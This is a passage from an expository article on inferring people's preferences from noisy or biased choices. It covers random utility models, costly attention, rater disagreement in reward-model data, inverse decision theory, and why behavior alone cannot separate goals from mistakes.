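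When the options look interchangeable beforehand, every P₀ is equal and the formula becomes the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/λ. The rationality parameter β then reflects how hard it is to acquire information, and doubling all the values has the same effect on choice as halving λ. These choices fit a random utility model. If the options don't look interchangeable, P₀ can change with the menu, and regularity may fail.

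Matějka and McKay prove this with a problem that has three options and two possible states of the world. For example, suppose it rains on 80 percent of afternoons. A person can visit a museum, worth 1/2 in any weather, or walk in the park, worth 1 if it is dry and 0 if it rains. With λ = 1/2, finding out about the weather isn't worth the effort, so they always go to the museum. Then a friend offers them an umbrella stall to run, worth 2 in the rain and −2 when it is dry. A wrong guess about the weather now matters more, so they look into it, and on dry afternoons they now walk in the park about 99 percent of the time.

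The stall raised the share of afternoons with a walk from zero to about a fifth. The random utility model can't explain this even if we sort the afternoons by weather, because the share rises on dry afternoons and also, very slightly, on wet ones. The person liked dry walks all along but, before the stall, had no reason to find out which afternoons were dry. An analyst who let tastes depend on the menu could fit the same choices by wrongly supposing that the stall made the person fond of walking.

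When paying attention takes effort, people may also never choose a good option. In another of Matějka and McKay's examples, a traveler chooses between a train worth 1/2 and two buses, each equally likely to be fast, and worth 1, or slow, and worth 0. If the buses tend to be fast on different days, the traveler does best by trying to find the faster bus. With λ = .4 and a correlation of −.4 between the buses, the traveler never takes the train, even though both buses are slow on 15 percent of days. A value learner that assumed random utility would conclude that the traveler always prefers one bus or the other to the train, although the train is as good as either bus on average.

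Unlike the slip model, the costly attention model also rules out choosing an option that the person knows is worse in every possible case. If they know which bill is the $10, they take it every time, however hard it is to get information. Costly attention can explain why a person takes the $5 bill 5 percent of the time only if they are unsure which bill is which.

### Learning one's own utility

*Noisy Cognition and Economic Decision Making* (2022) starts from perception, where the random firing of neurons adds noise to the early processing of many sensory features. It notes that a person can make the best possible estimate from noisy internal information and still choose randomly. Noise can also arise after a person has perceived the facts accurately, since they may see the options clearly and still not know how much they would like each one.

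The simplest case is Thurstone's model, in which the person forms a noisy impression of each option and picks the one that makes the best impression. If the noise doesn't depend on the menu, these choices always fit a random utility model whose utilities are the impressions. Suppose A suits the person better than B, but B sometimes makes the better impression. The random utility model then implies that the person wants B on those occasions, although they would be glad if someone told them that A suits them better.

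A more careful chooser may depart from random utility by drawing conclusions from comparisons. In *Random Choice and Learning*, Natenzon (2019) models a person who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and finds some pairs of options easier to compare than others. Suppose this person can't tell whether they would like apartment x or y more, and picks each half the time. Then apartment z becomes available in the same building as x, with the same layout but less light. They can see that x is better than z, but they still can't compare either one with y.

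Suppose the person initially treats the three utilities as independent draws from one normal distribution. Since x is better than z, the person expects x to lie .56 standard deviations above the average, while the best guess for y is still the average. The person therefore picks x every time, so adding z raises x's share from 50 to 100 percent. Better information about y would weaken the effect, and a person who knew all three utilities would ignore z.

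In the attraction effect, adding an apartment z that is similar to x but clearly worse makes people more likely to choose x. Natenzon's model can produce this effect and also the *compromise effect*, in which people choose an option more often when a new one makes it the middle choice. Neither effect requires the person's utilities to change. In the attraction effect, the person treats the fact that x is better than z as evidence that x is good. This reasoning is sound if z is an ordinary apartment that happened to be available. But if a rental agent chose a dark apartment as z to make x look good, the comparison is poor evidence for x, and someone who reasons the same way will make a predictable mistake.

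Being unsure of one's own utility covers more behavior than random utility does. The apartment example shows that uncertainty can produce choices that no random utility model fits, and a person with fixed but unknown utilities can also imitate any random utility model. Suppose they consider one utility function possible for each ranking of the options, plus the true one, which they think very unlikely. Before choosing, they get a hint that points to one of the rankings. They expect the hint to be right, but if the true function holds, the hint is random and points to each ranking with the probability that the random utility model gives it. By following the hints, the person matches the model on every menu.

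The idea is hard to test if the hints can change in any way from menu to menu, because uncertainty about utility can then explain any choices, just as menu-dependent tastes can. The theory becomes more testable when the chooser's information is derived from the cost of acquiring it. Matějka and McKay prove that if an option becomes better in some cases and worse in none, their chooser will not pick it less often overall.

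When the information is fixed, improving an option can make a person less likely to choose it. In their example, two states are equally likely. Option 1 pays −2 in the first state and 4 in the second, while option 2 pays 0 in the first and −2 in the second. The person sees only a noisy signal of option 2's payoff, but it is clear enough to reveal the state, so they choose option 2 in the first state. If option 2 improves to pay 0 in both states, the signal no longer reveals the state, and the person always chooses option 1 because it pays more on average.

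### Deliberate spreading

Some people vary their choices on purpose. A *perturbed utility* model describes a person who chooses the probabilities themselves, so as to maximize

Σ [ p(a)·v(a) − c(p(a)) ], where the sum runs over every option a in M.

The cost c rises faster and faster as the probability of one option grows, so the person spreads their choices across the options. The cost may represent the effort of controlling one's actions, a liking for variety, or caution about which option is better. With c(p) = p·log(p)/β, subtracting the cost is equivalent to adding the entropy bonus from which machine-learning researchers derive the Boltzmann rule.

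Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm showed in 2002 that on any one menu, perturbed utility can reproduce a broad class of models that add random terms to fixed values. Those models cannot always reproduce perturbed utility. Drew Fudenberg, Ryota Iijima and Tomasz Strzalecki studied the version above in 2015, with the same cost function for every option and menu. This version satisfies regularity, because when a new option takes some of the probability, the person lowers the shares of the others to restore the balance between value and cost. With three options, regularity is enough for a random utility model to fit.

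With four options, there may be no distribution of rankings that fits the choices, as in the earlier four-option example. For a suitable cost function, a person picks x over y 31 percent of the time. Adding either z or w alone lowers x's share to 30 percent, but adding both lowers it to 21 percent. Under any distribution of rankings, adding both could lower x's share by at most 2 points, the sum of the two separate drops, but here it falls by 10.

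When people spread their choices for other reasons, those choices can violate regularity. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. A cautious person offered either $10 if the next ball is red or $4 for certain may take the $4. If they can also bet on black, they can toss a coin to pick a color, which gives them an even chance of $10 whatever the urn contains. Bets on red then rise from zero to half of all choices. Caliari and Petri cite a theorem by Simone Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues about choices among lotteries, which links violations of regularity to deliberate randomizing by people who like mixtures.

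A random utility model can fit a person's choices and still lead to bad advice. It represents the person as wanting one option today and another tomorrow, when they may want variety itself. An assistant that always provided the option with the highest v would help someone who chooses other options by mistake, but could make someone who values variety worse off.

### Constant biases

A bias may involve no randomness. Consider a myopic person who gives later consequences half their true weight. A dessert gives them 3 units of pleasure now and 5 units of harm later, so it is 2 units worse than no dessert. When deciding, they value it at 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so they eat it every time. An analyst who assigns the dessert a utility of 0.5 and no dessert a utility of zero will predict every choice correctly but wrongly conclude that eating the dessert is in the person's interest.

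Loss aversion can work the same way. Suppose a coin toss wins $15 or loses $10, and a person counts losses double. The toss is worth $2.50 on average, but they value it at 7.5 − 10 = −2.5 and refuse. If a loss really hurts them twice as much as an equal gain pleases them, −2.5 is the correct value. If they merely overestimate how much it will hurt, the refusal is a mistake, but the fitted utility is still −2.5.

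Let u(a) be what option a is worth to the person, and let b(a) be the distortion that the bias adds. The person always picks the option with the highest w(a) = u(a) + b(a). Since w is itself a utility function, a random utility model that gives w probability 1 fits the person's choices perfectly. If the person also makes Boltzmann errors, a value learner with unlimited data will estimate w up to a constant, and the noise will not help it separate u from b.

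This works only if the distortion depends on the option alone. When the myopic person decides today whether to have a dessert next month, the pleasure and the harm are both in the future, so the person values the dessert at 1.5 − 2.5 = −1 and refuses it. When the day comes, they will eat it. A single utility for the dessert cannot fit both decisions, so the analyst would have to treat "dessert now" and "dessert next month" as different goods. Loss aversion raises the same problem when the person measures losses from the best price on the menu, because the distortion then depends on what else is for sale.

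### Distortions as the best use of limited precision

Some researchers argue that distorted values are close to the best that a noisy brain can do. Suppose a person wants as many dollars as possible but compares sums on an internal scale from 0 to 1. They choose by the Boltzmann rule with β = 4, applied to positions on this scale, and cannot make their comparisons more precise. They place $1 at 0 and $3 at 1. Nine in ten of their choices are between $1 and $2, and the rest are between $2 and $3.

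If the person places $2 halfway along the scale, they make a mistake in 12 percent of all choices. If they move it to 0.9, they make mistakes in only 2.7 percent of the common choices and 40 percent of the rare ones, or 6.4 percent overall. Each mistake costs a dollar, so the distorted scale cuts their losses nearly in half. But an analyst who inferred utilities from these choices would conclude that the person values the second dollar nine times as much as the third, when they actually value the two equally.

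The argument counts the distortion as efficient because it assumes the person wants to maximize average dollars. If the third dollar gave them less satisfaction, the same choices could reflect a taste instead. An efficient scale, unlike a fixed taste, should change with the mix of choices, widening the gap between $2 and $3 if choices between them became common. When experimenters changed which distortion would earn the most, people adapted. This makes a fixed taste for money a less likely explanation of those distortions, though it doesn't establish that people care only about average earnings outside the laboratory.

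The person can still make mistakes with an efficient scale. When they take $2 over $3, they lose a dollar by their own standard, and an assistant with a more precise scale could help them.

| Mechanism | How the person chooses | Does a random utility model fit? | What the person seems to want if it is recast as preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform slips | Best option with probability 1 − ε, otherwise any option at random | Always, if the slip rate is the same on every menu | Less money on the occasions when they slip |
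| Overlooked options | Best of the options they notice | Always, if they notice each option independently and equally often on every menu; sometimes otherwise | To go without an option they did not see |
| Costly attention | Probability proportional to P₀(a)·exp(v(a)/λ) | Sometimes, as when all options look alike beforehand | Whatever they chose with limited information; where regularity fails, tastes that change with the menu |
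| Learning one's own utility | Highest estimate of their own utility | Sometimes, as when they judge each option only by its own impression | Whatever made the best impression; with decoys, tastes that change with the menu |
| Deliberate spreading | Probabilities that maximize average value minus a cost of concentration | Sometimes; always for the version above with up to three options | One option today and another tomorrow, rather than a spread |
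| Constant bias | Highest u(a) + b(a) | Always, with no randomness, if the bias does not depend on the menu | The biased value, such as a dessert that does more harm than good |

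## What choice frequencies cannot reveal

Slips, overlooked options and changing tastes can all produce the same choice frequencies, so an observer who knows only how often a person picks each option may be unable to tell which of them is the cause. Even knowing the right kind of model may not be enough, because different parameter values in the same model can produce the same frequencies. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely, assuming the model is correct. Some quantities that are very important for acting on other people's behalf are not identifiable from choice frequencies.

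### The scale of utility

If the person who picks A 88 times in 100 is Boltzmann-rational, we can infer only the product of β and the utility gap from the choices. This product equals the log odds, ln(.88/.12), or about 2, so a gap of 2 with β = 1 fits the choices as well as a gap of 1 with β = 2. Offering more options doesn't help separate β from the utilities, because multiplying every utility by ten and dividing β by ten leaves the choice probabilities the same on every menu.

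The zero point of the scale is arbitrary too. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding a constant to every score in a Bradley-Terry model leaves its predictions unchanged. When people only compare responses to the same prompt, the constant can differ from one prompt to the next. A reward model may score an answer about cooking at 3 and an answer about tax law at 1, but this doesn't mean the cooking answer is better.

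The ratio of two utility gaps is identifiable if β is the same for both choices. If the log odds are 2 for A over B and 1 for B over C, the gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C, whatever β is. But if the person finds B and C harder to compare, β may be lower for that pair, and in that case the inferred ratio would be wrong.

The problem is worse when an observer compares people. Suppose an assistant must choose one option for two people to maximize their total utility. The first person picks A over B 88 percent of the time, and the second picks B over A 73 percent of the time, which gives log odds of about 2 and 1. If β = 1 for both, the first person prefers A by 2 units and the second prefers B by 1, so the assistant should choose A. The choices fit just as well if the second person's β is 1/4, but then that person prefers B by 4 units and the assistant should choose B.

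Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere warned in 1993 that differences in noise can mislead researchers who compare utilities estimated for two groups. If one group chooses more noisily, all its estimates shrink by the same factor, even if the groups have identical tastes. Swait and Louviere proposed checking whether a single factor accounts for the whole difference before concluding that tastes differ. But this check can't distinguish a group that chooses more noisily from one that cares half as much about everything, because either difference would shrink all the estimates by the same factor.

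Later models let β vary from person to person. Stephane Hess and Kenneth Train showed in 2017 that these models cannot separate differences in noise from other reasons why tastes are correlated. For example, the travelers who respond most to fares may also respond most to travel time. They may choose more carefully, or they may care more about both money and time. In a model that allows only the first explanation, any real difference in how much people care will appear as a difference in noise. Separating the two requires other evidence, such as how long people take to choose.

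### Which preferences go together

Utility functions that vary from draw to draw raise a different problem, which doesn't involve scale at all. In 1998 Peter Fishburn gave an example with four options and two distributions of rankings:

| | Half of the draws | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| First distribution | abcd | badc |
| Second distribution | abdc | bacd |

Four options make 11 menus of two or more, and the two distributions give the same choice probabilities on all of them. If a menu includes both a and b, each is chosen half the time, and if it includes only one of them, that one is always chosen. The only menu with neither is c and d, where each is chosen half the time under both distributions.

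The distributions differ in which preferences occur together. Under the first, anyone who prefers a to b also prefers c to d, while under the second, anyone who prefers a to b prefers d to c. Suppose an assistant sees a customer take a over b and later has to pick c or d for the same customer. If the customer has a fixed ranking, the right pick is always c under the first distribution and always d under the second, so the assistant can't work out which to pick from choice frequencies alone.

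If the rankings vary between people, the observer can solve this by following each person across menus. If they vary by occasion, a person may draw a new ranking before the next choice, so the observer may never see two choices from the same draw.

*On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) describes Fishburn's construction as exchanging the lower parts of two rankings while keeping the upper parts fixed. There is room for such exchanges when there are more independent ranking probabilities than independent choice probabilities. With three options, there are five of each, since the probabilities of the six rankings must add up to 1. With four options, there are 23 independent ranking probabilities but only 17 independent choice probabilities. With ten options, there are 3,628,799 and 4,097.

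Choice probabilities determine the Block-Marschak sums, which show how often a given set of options fills the top places in a ranking with a given option next. But these probabilities do not reveal how the order within the top set is related to the order of the options below it.

Christopher Turansick showed in 2022 exactly when choice frequencies determine the whole distribution over rankings. They don't if two rankings in the distribution have the same options in their top places but in a different order, and also order the remaining options differently. For example, abcd and badc both rank a and b above c and d, but order each pair differently. An even mix of abcd and dcba can be recovered from choice frequencies, because the two rankings never have the same set of options on top.

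For a Boltzmann-rational person, the Gumbel terms give every ranking some probability. With four or more options, other distributions of rankings therefore fit the person's choices equally well. An analyst can still estimate β times each utility, up to a constant, but only by assuming independent Gumbel terms, an assumption the choices alone cannot confirm.

### Lotteries

Choice frequencies can determine a unique distribution of preferences if the possible preferences are restricted. Gul and Pesendorfer proved that if people choose among lotteries and always maximize expected utility, the choice probabilities determine the distribution of their utility functions.

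Suppose there are three prizes, $0, $10 and $20, and set the utility of $0 at 0 and of $20 at 1. The only unknown is the utility of $10. When people choose between $10 for certain and a gamble that pays $20 with probability t and $0 otherwise, they take the $10 if its utility is above t. If 70 percent take it at t = .5 and 40 percent take it at t = .6, then 30 percent have a utility for $10 between .5 and .6. The observer can find the whole distribution of this utility by varying t.

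With more prizes, there are several unknown utilities, and Lin gives a short proof that the observer can still learn their joint distribution. The observer looks at choices between one lottery that gives every prize some chance and other lotteries that shift those chances slightly in every possible direction. Each choice depends on a weighted sum of the person's utilities, so the observer can work out the distribution of every such sum from the choice frequencies. By a standard theorem of Harald Cramér and Herman Wold, these distributions determine the joint distribution of the utilities.

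Coin tosses can separate Fishburn's two distributions in this way. Suppose everyone values their favorite of a and b 2 units more than the other, and the same for c and d. They choose between a coin toss for a or c and a coin toss for b or d. Under the first distribution, each person has one toss that gives them a favorite whichever way the coin lands, so they prefer that toss by 2 units. Under the second, each toss gives them a favorite only half the time, so they value the tosses equally. If the observer adds a bonus worth 1 unit to the toss for b or d, half the people still choose the toss for a or c under the first distribution, but nobody does under the second.

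This depends on people valuing a coin toss at the average of its two prizes, and experiments since the 1950s have found that many people don't choose lotteries that way. Lin therefore looks at whether uniqueness survives in more flexible theories:

| Theory of choice among lotteries | Do choice probabilities determine the distribution of preferences? |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | Yes |
| Disappointment aversion: people also give less weight, or more, to the part of a prize that exceeds what the lottery is worth overall | Yes |
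| Weighted expected utility: each prize has a weight as well as a utility | Yes with three prizes, no with four or more |
| Betweenness: a blend of two lotteries always ranks between them | Not in general |

Every preference in these results ranks a lottery higher when probability shifts from a smaller prize to a larger one. The counterexample for betweenness is a version of Fishburn's swap in which two preferences exchange their rankings of all the lotteries worse than the middle prize. Whether uniqueness holds doesn't depend only on how many numbers describe a preference. Lin notes that it also holds for a theory in which people evaluate each option by its worst case over a set of beliefs, although such a set may take infinitely many numbers to describe.

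A theory may be wrong even if only one distribution of preferences within it fits the choice frequencies. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2020) describes a population in which nobody maximizes expected utility but whose choice frequencies match those of people who do. Everyone in it has weighted-utility preferences, spread evenly so that their departures from expected utility cancel out. An analyst who assumed expected utility would find exactly one distribution that fits perfectly, even though it describes nobody in the population. Some of these preferences don't favor larger prizes, so the example doesn't conflict with the three-prize result in the table.

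### Following one person across menus

The same 2020 paper shows that, with three prizes, the distribution of weighted-utility preferences becomes identifiable if the observer can link each person's choices from three pairs of lotteries at a time, rather than seeing only the totals for each pair.

If a person has one fixed ranking and never errs, their linked choices from all the pairs reveal the entire ranking. An observer often wants to learn less, perhaps to protect the person's privacy. Kumar (2026), in *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments*, works out which groups of rankings an observer can tell apart using some set of menus, without learning anything more. For example, a choice from the menu of x, y and z reveals only the favorite, which sorts the six possible rankings into three groups. Adding the menus of x and y and of x and z reveals the full ranking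 unless x is the favorite, in which case the order of y and z remains unknown.

For some simple questions, no set of menus reveals the answer and nothing else. One is whether y is the person's least favorite option. To answer it, the observer must tell xyz from xzy, and only the menu of y and z does that. But this menu also separates yzx from zyx, although y isn't last in either. Similarly, no set of menus reveals only which two of three acceptable products a shopper likes most. Kumar proves that if any set of menus reveals exactly what the observer wants, there is one smallest such set, which all the others contain.

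### Disagreement among raters

Developers who fit reward models often pool raters' comparisons without tracking who made them. If 70 percent of the comparisons for one question favor response A over response B, the raters may be split into two camps, each rater may be unsure, or many may have no preference and choose only because the form requires it.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out how much the 70/30 split leaves open. They score an answer as +1 if the rater prefers A, −1 if the rater prefers B, and 0 if the rater has no strict preference, which includes ties, refusals and pairs the rater can't compare. When the form requires a choice, a 0 turns into A or B by the toss of a fair coin. Each rater has an average score m on the question, which is what their answers would average over many independent repetitions. Three quantities then describe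 the population:

- μ is the average of m over all raters, and equals the share of answers for A minus the share for B.
- τ is the variance of m between raters, and measures persistent disagreement.
- α is the share of answers that are really 0, called hidden ties here for short.

The 70/30 split gives μ = .7 − .3 = .4. It doesn't determine τ or α, but it does limit them:

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

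These limits hold because ties pull a rater's average toward zero. If a rater has no preference on a share a of occasions, their average m is at most 1 − a away from zero. Averaging this bound over raters gives the first limit. Since m lies between −1 and 1, m² is also at most 1 − a, so the average of m² over raters is at most 1 − α. Subtracting μ² from that average gives the variance τ, and so the second limit. Saravanan and colleagues also prove that every combination within the limits is possible.

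With μ = .4, hidden ties can make up anything from none of the answers to 60 percent of them. If there are none, persistent disagreement can be anywhere from 0 to 1 − .16 = .84. Four populations at the edges of this range all produce the same 70/30 split:

| Raters | τ | α | How often a rater's second answer differs from the first | How often raters abstain, if they can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each one prefers A on 70% of occasions and B on 30% | 0 | 0 | 42% | Never |
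| 70% always prefer A and 30% always prefer B | .84 | 0 | Never | Never |
| Each one prefers A on 40% of occasions and has no preference on 60% | 0 | .6 | 42% | 60% |
| 40% always prefer A and 60% never have a preference | .24 | .6 | 30% | 60% |

Asking each rater the same question twice identifies τ. If a rater's two answers are independent draws with average m, their product averages m², so the product averages τ + μ² over all raters. If 30 percent of raters reverse themselves, the product is +1 for 70 percent and −1 for 30 percent, for an average of .4, so τ = .4 − .16 = .24. Comparing rates of disagreement gives the same result. Two different raters disagree 42 percent of the time here, while raters disagree with themselves 30 percent of the time, and the difference of .12 equals τ/2.

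Asking raters the same question again can't reveal hidden ties, since raters in the first and third populations reverse themselves equally often. Letting raters abstain identifies α directly, but it doesn't distinguish the first population from the second. An observer needs both kinds of data to tell all four populations apart.

Both methods rest on strong assumptions. If raters remember their first answer, the repeats aren't independent, and the observer mistakes memory for conviction. In the first population, if raters repeated their earlier answer half the time, they would reverse themselves only 21 percent of the time, and the observer would estimate τ at .42, although the true value is 0. Raters with no preference must also choose as if by a fair coin. If 30 percent of raters prefer A, 30 percent prefer B and the rest have no preference but always pick the first response on the screen,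 the split is again 70/30 whenever A comes first. Then even the estimate of μ is wrong. Abstention works only if raters abstain exactly when they have no strict preference, and not to save effort.

Each population calls for a different response. A developer might average out the noise of unsure raters, build separate models for two camps, or ask for more detail where people see no difference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no test based on anonymous forced choices can reliably tell apart two populations with the same split. In their simulations, a rule that used only such choices picked the right response little more often than chance. Only a rule that also used repeated answers and abstentions reliably distinguished all three cases.

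Gathering the extra data for every question would be expensive, but it might be feasible for a sample. Just linking the same rater's answers to different questions can help. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) aims to train one language model to optimize the average reward of a varied population, and gives two linked answers from the same rater as an example of the minimal extra information needed.

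A high τ still doesn't show that people want different things. Saravanan and colleagues note that lasting disagreement may come from different readings of the instructions. It may also come from mistakes. A rater who always mistakes length for quality will give the same answer twice, as will one who really likes long answers. If all raters made this mistake, it would produce no disagreement.

### What pairs recover and what a third option adds

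Pukdee and colleagues show that, even if raters follow no particular model, pairwise comparisons recover the probability that one response beats another for a given prompt, for every pair that people compare. The Bradley-Terry model goes further by fitting one score to each response. If no set of scores matches the true probabilities, fitting the model gives the closest match, with more weight on the pairs that people compare more often.

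The scores can therefore depend on which pairs the developers chose. In the earlier example of a cycle, people prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, with probability 2/3 each. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted scores are equal, and the model predicts an even split for every pair. If they never compare z with x, the scores fit the other two pairs exactly, and the model predicts that 80 percent of people would choose x over z, when only a third would.

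Pairwise choice frequencies also cannot reveal opposite tastes that cancel out. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) considers raters whose utilities are weighted sums of known features of a response, such as its formality, and who choose by the Boltzmann rule. If half the raters have one set of weights and half have the exact opposite, the group splits evenly on every pair, however strong their tastes are, just as it would if every rater were indifferent.

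A third option makes it possible to tell raters with opposite tastes from indifferent ones. Suppose three responses have formality scores of −1, 0 and 1, and half the raters have a weight of 2 on formality while the other half have −2. A rater with weight 2 picks the formal response with probability .87, the neutral one with .12 and the informal one with .02. For a rater with weight −2, the probabilities for the formal and informal responses are swapped. Overall, the raters pick the neutral response 12 percent of the time, while indifferent raters would pick it a third of the time. With weaker weights of 1 and −1, the neutral response gets 24 percent. Its share thus shows how strong the opposite tastes are, even if each rater makes only one choice.

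Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from a 2012 proof by Jeremy Fox and co-authors. If enough people each choose the best of three responses once, their choices identify the whole distribution of weights. This requires that the features vary enough across the responses, that their values not depend on who sees them, and that extreme weights be rare enough. Having each person compare many varied pairs would also work, but the number of pairs has to grow with the number of features, and a realistic reward model has very many features.

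The result also depends on the Boltzmann rule describing the noise within each rater correctly. A single choice per person can't show whether the weights are stable. If every rater's weight switched at random between 2 and −2 from day to day, the neutral response would get the same 12 percent, and only questioning the same raters repeatedly would reveal the switching. The scale problem also remains. Each fitted weight is β times the rater's actual weight, so careful raters with mild tastes look the same as careless raters with strong ones.

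Identifiable quantities can still be hard to estimate, and a small simulation suggests that the practical gain from best-of-three choices can be modest. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites, and recorded one choice from each user. When their method learned from best-of-three choices instead of pairs, its accuracy in predicting preferences rose from 52 to 58 percent for one of the opposite personalities and from 55 to 58 percent for the other, but fell from 65 to 63 percent for the third personality. Models that knew each user's personality and had plenty of data reached 71 to 77 percent.

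### Beliefs and utilities

Many choices depend on both what a person expects to happen and what they want. Expected utility multiplies the probability of each event by the utility of its outcome. When that utility can depend on which event occurs, choices reveal only the products, so a false belief can be mistaken for a preference.

For example, a person buys a $40 warranty for a phone. They may think the phone has a 20 percent chance of breaking and mind a broken phone as much as losing $300, which makes the warranty worth 0.20 × $300 = $60 to them. Or they may think the chance is 5 percent and mind a broken phone as much as losing $1,200, which also makes the warranty worth $60. Offering the warranty at other prices would confirm that it is worth $60 to them, but not show how likely they think a break is or how much they would mind it.

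If the true chance is 5 percent, an adviser needs to know which account is correct. Under the first, the warranty is worth only $15 and the person would be better off without it, but under the second they are right to buy it. An adviser who assumes that the person's beliefs are accurate will mistake the false belief for a strong dislike of broken phones.

A side bet can help show how likely the person thinks the phone is to break. The person could choose between $10 if the phone breaks and $10 if a ball drawn from an urn is red. If they switch to the urn once more than 20 percent of its balls are red, they seem to think the phone has a 20 percent chance of breaking. But this assumes that $10 is worth the same to them whether or not the phone breaks, and people may need money more when their phone is broken.

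*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) avoids the problem by assuming that the decision maker and the observer both know the true probabilities. Its method, *inverse decision theory*, infers how a person weighs two kinds of mistake. The main example is an emergency doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let q be the probability that a patient is having one, given the medical evidence. The losses from the two mistakes are scaled to add up to 1, so needless treatment has a loss of c and a missed heart attack has a loss of 1 − c. Treating has an expected loss of (1 − q)·c, and not treating has an expected loss of q·(1 − c). The first is lower when q exceeds c, so the best rule is to treat every such patient.

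The observer can therefore infer the cost c from the probability at which the doctor starts treating. If the doctor treats patients whose probability of a heart attack is above 10 percent and sends the others home, then c = .1, and the doctor considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as needless treatment. When patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 370 decisions are enough to estimate c to within .01 with 95 percent confidence.

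Doctors' treatment choices can reveal their priorities only when diagnoses are uncertain. If tests always showed whether a patient was having a heart attack, every doctor would treat the same patients, even if their priorities differed. Cases near the threshold are informative because doctors with different priorities handle them differently.

Inverse decision theory can also deal with some systematic mistakes. A hurried doctor, for example, may look only at blood pressure and heart rate. This doctor's decisions would seem inconsistent to someone with the full medical records, since some low-risk patients get treatment and some high-risk patients don't. But if the doctor uses those two measurements as well as possible, an observer can calculate the probability of a heart attack from them alone and find the threshold as before. Laidlaw and Russell show that the cost can be identifiable even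 if the observer doesn't know which measurements the doctor uses, although this requires more data and a further technical condition. But if the observer assumes only that the doctor's rule is close to the best one, even unlimited data will not determine the cost.

What the method infers depends heavily on the assumption about probabilities. Suppose the doctor overestimates every patient's risk by a factor of two near the threshold. The doctor means to treat patients above 10 percent but treats everyone above 5 percent. An analyst using the method would then conclude that the doctor considers a missed heart attack 19 times as bad as needless treatment, when the doctor actually considers it nine times as bad. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that analysts rarely know the true probabilities in practice, and that people may not minimize expected costs at all.

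"Modeling human noise and bias as preference uncertainty" also proposes using the method to test for unfair treatment. Suppose a doctor treats insured patients when their risk of a heart attack is above 10 percent, but uninsured patients only when it is above 20 percent. Under the method, this implies that the doctor puts less weight on missed heart attacks among the uninsured. But a doctor who cared equally about both groups would make the same decisions if they underestimated uninsured patients' risk by half. Accurate information about the risks should change the decisions of the doctor who underestimates them, but not those of the doctor who cares less about uninsured patients.

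## Inferring goals and mistakes together from behavior

An observer who knew what a doctor would do in every possible situation, including after receiving accurate information about patients' risks, still could not tell which of the doctor's decisions were mistakes. A doctor who starts treating more uninsured patients after seeing accurate risk figures may have corrected a false belief, or the figures may have made the doctor care more about those patients. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that without further assumptions, a person's behavior never determines both what they want and what they get wrong.

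Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair, a planner p and a reward function R. The reward function, whose values lie between −1 and 1, represents what the person wants. The *planner* maps a reward function to a *policy*, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all the person's rationality and irrationality, so an impatient person has a different planner from a patient one. The observer knows the environment and the policy π = p(R) perfectly, and has to infer p and R from them.

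### Any goal can fit

For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner turns R into π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

Behavior therefore doesn't rule out any goal. Observing the person in new environments can reduce the ambiguity that remains when the planner is known, but it doesn't help here because the policy already covers every situation.

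The myopic person from the earlier dessert example eats dessert when they decide on the day, but refuses it when they decide a month ahead. All the following pairs fit that policy:

| Planner | Reward function | What an assistant would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic: gives later consequences half their weight | Dessert does more harm than good | Keep dessert away |
| Indifferent: outputs this policy for every reward function | Zero for everything | Nothing matters to the person |
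| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Leave the person's choices alone |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Prevent every choice the person makes |
| Reversed myopic: does what the myopic planner would do if every reward changed sign | Dessert does more good than harm | Serve dessert every time |

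An assistant that picks the wrong pair can do a lot of damage. Its *regret* is the reward the person loses because the assistant follows its own policy instead of the best one. Let D be the largest possible regret across all policies and reward functions. Every policy has a regret of at least D/2 under some reward function.

To see why, take a reward function R for which the best and worst policies differ by D in expected reward. The assistant's regret under R is the gap between the best policy and the assistant's policy. Under −R, the ranking of policies reverses, so the regret is the gap between the assistant's policy and the worst policy under R. The two gaps add up to D, so at least one is D/2 or more.

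Suppose an assistant gives a person option A or option B on each of ten days. The right option is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, but the assistant doesn't know which is which. If it always gives A, the person may end up with −10 instead of 10, a regret of 20. If it alternates, the person ends up with 0, so the regret is 10 whichever option is right. No plan can guarantee a regret below 10. This bound is for the worst case, so it doesn't mean that assistants will usually do this badly. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved the same bound in 2017 for agents that see a corrupted version of their reward function, and here the planner takes the place of the corruption.

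### Why simplicity may not help

Scientists face a similar problem when many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann mainly argue that this preference, known as Occam's razor, does not solve the problem here. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is a million bits long. Applying the planner in a compatible pair to the reward function produces the policy, and this step might take another 100 bits of code. No compatible pair can then be shorter than 999,900 bits, because adding those 100 bits would give a program for the policy shorter than a million bits.

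The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs in the table come close to that minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate because each repackages the policy. The indifferent pair's program is the policy plus an instruction to ignore the reward. The greedy pair's program is the policy, a rule that gives a reward of 1 to whatever action the policy prescribes, and an instruction to take the action with the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair's program is the greedy one with two minus signs added. If the additions to the policy take 200 bits, all three pairs are within 300 bits of the shortest pair.

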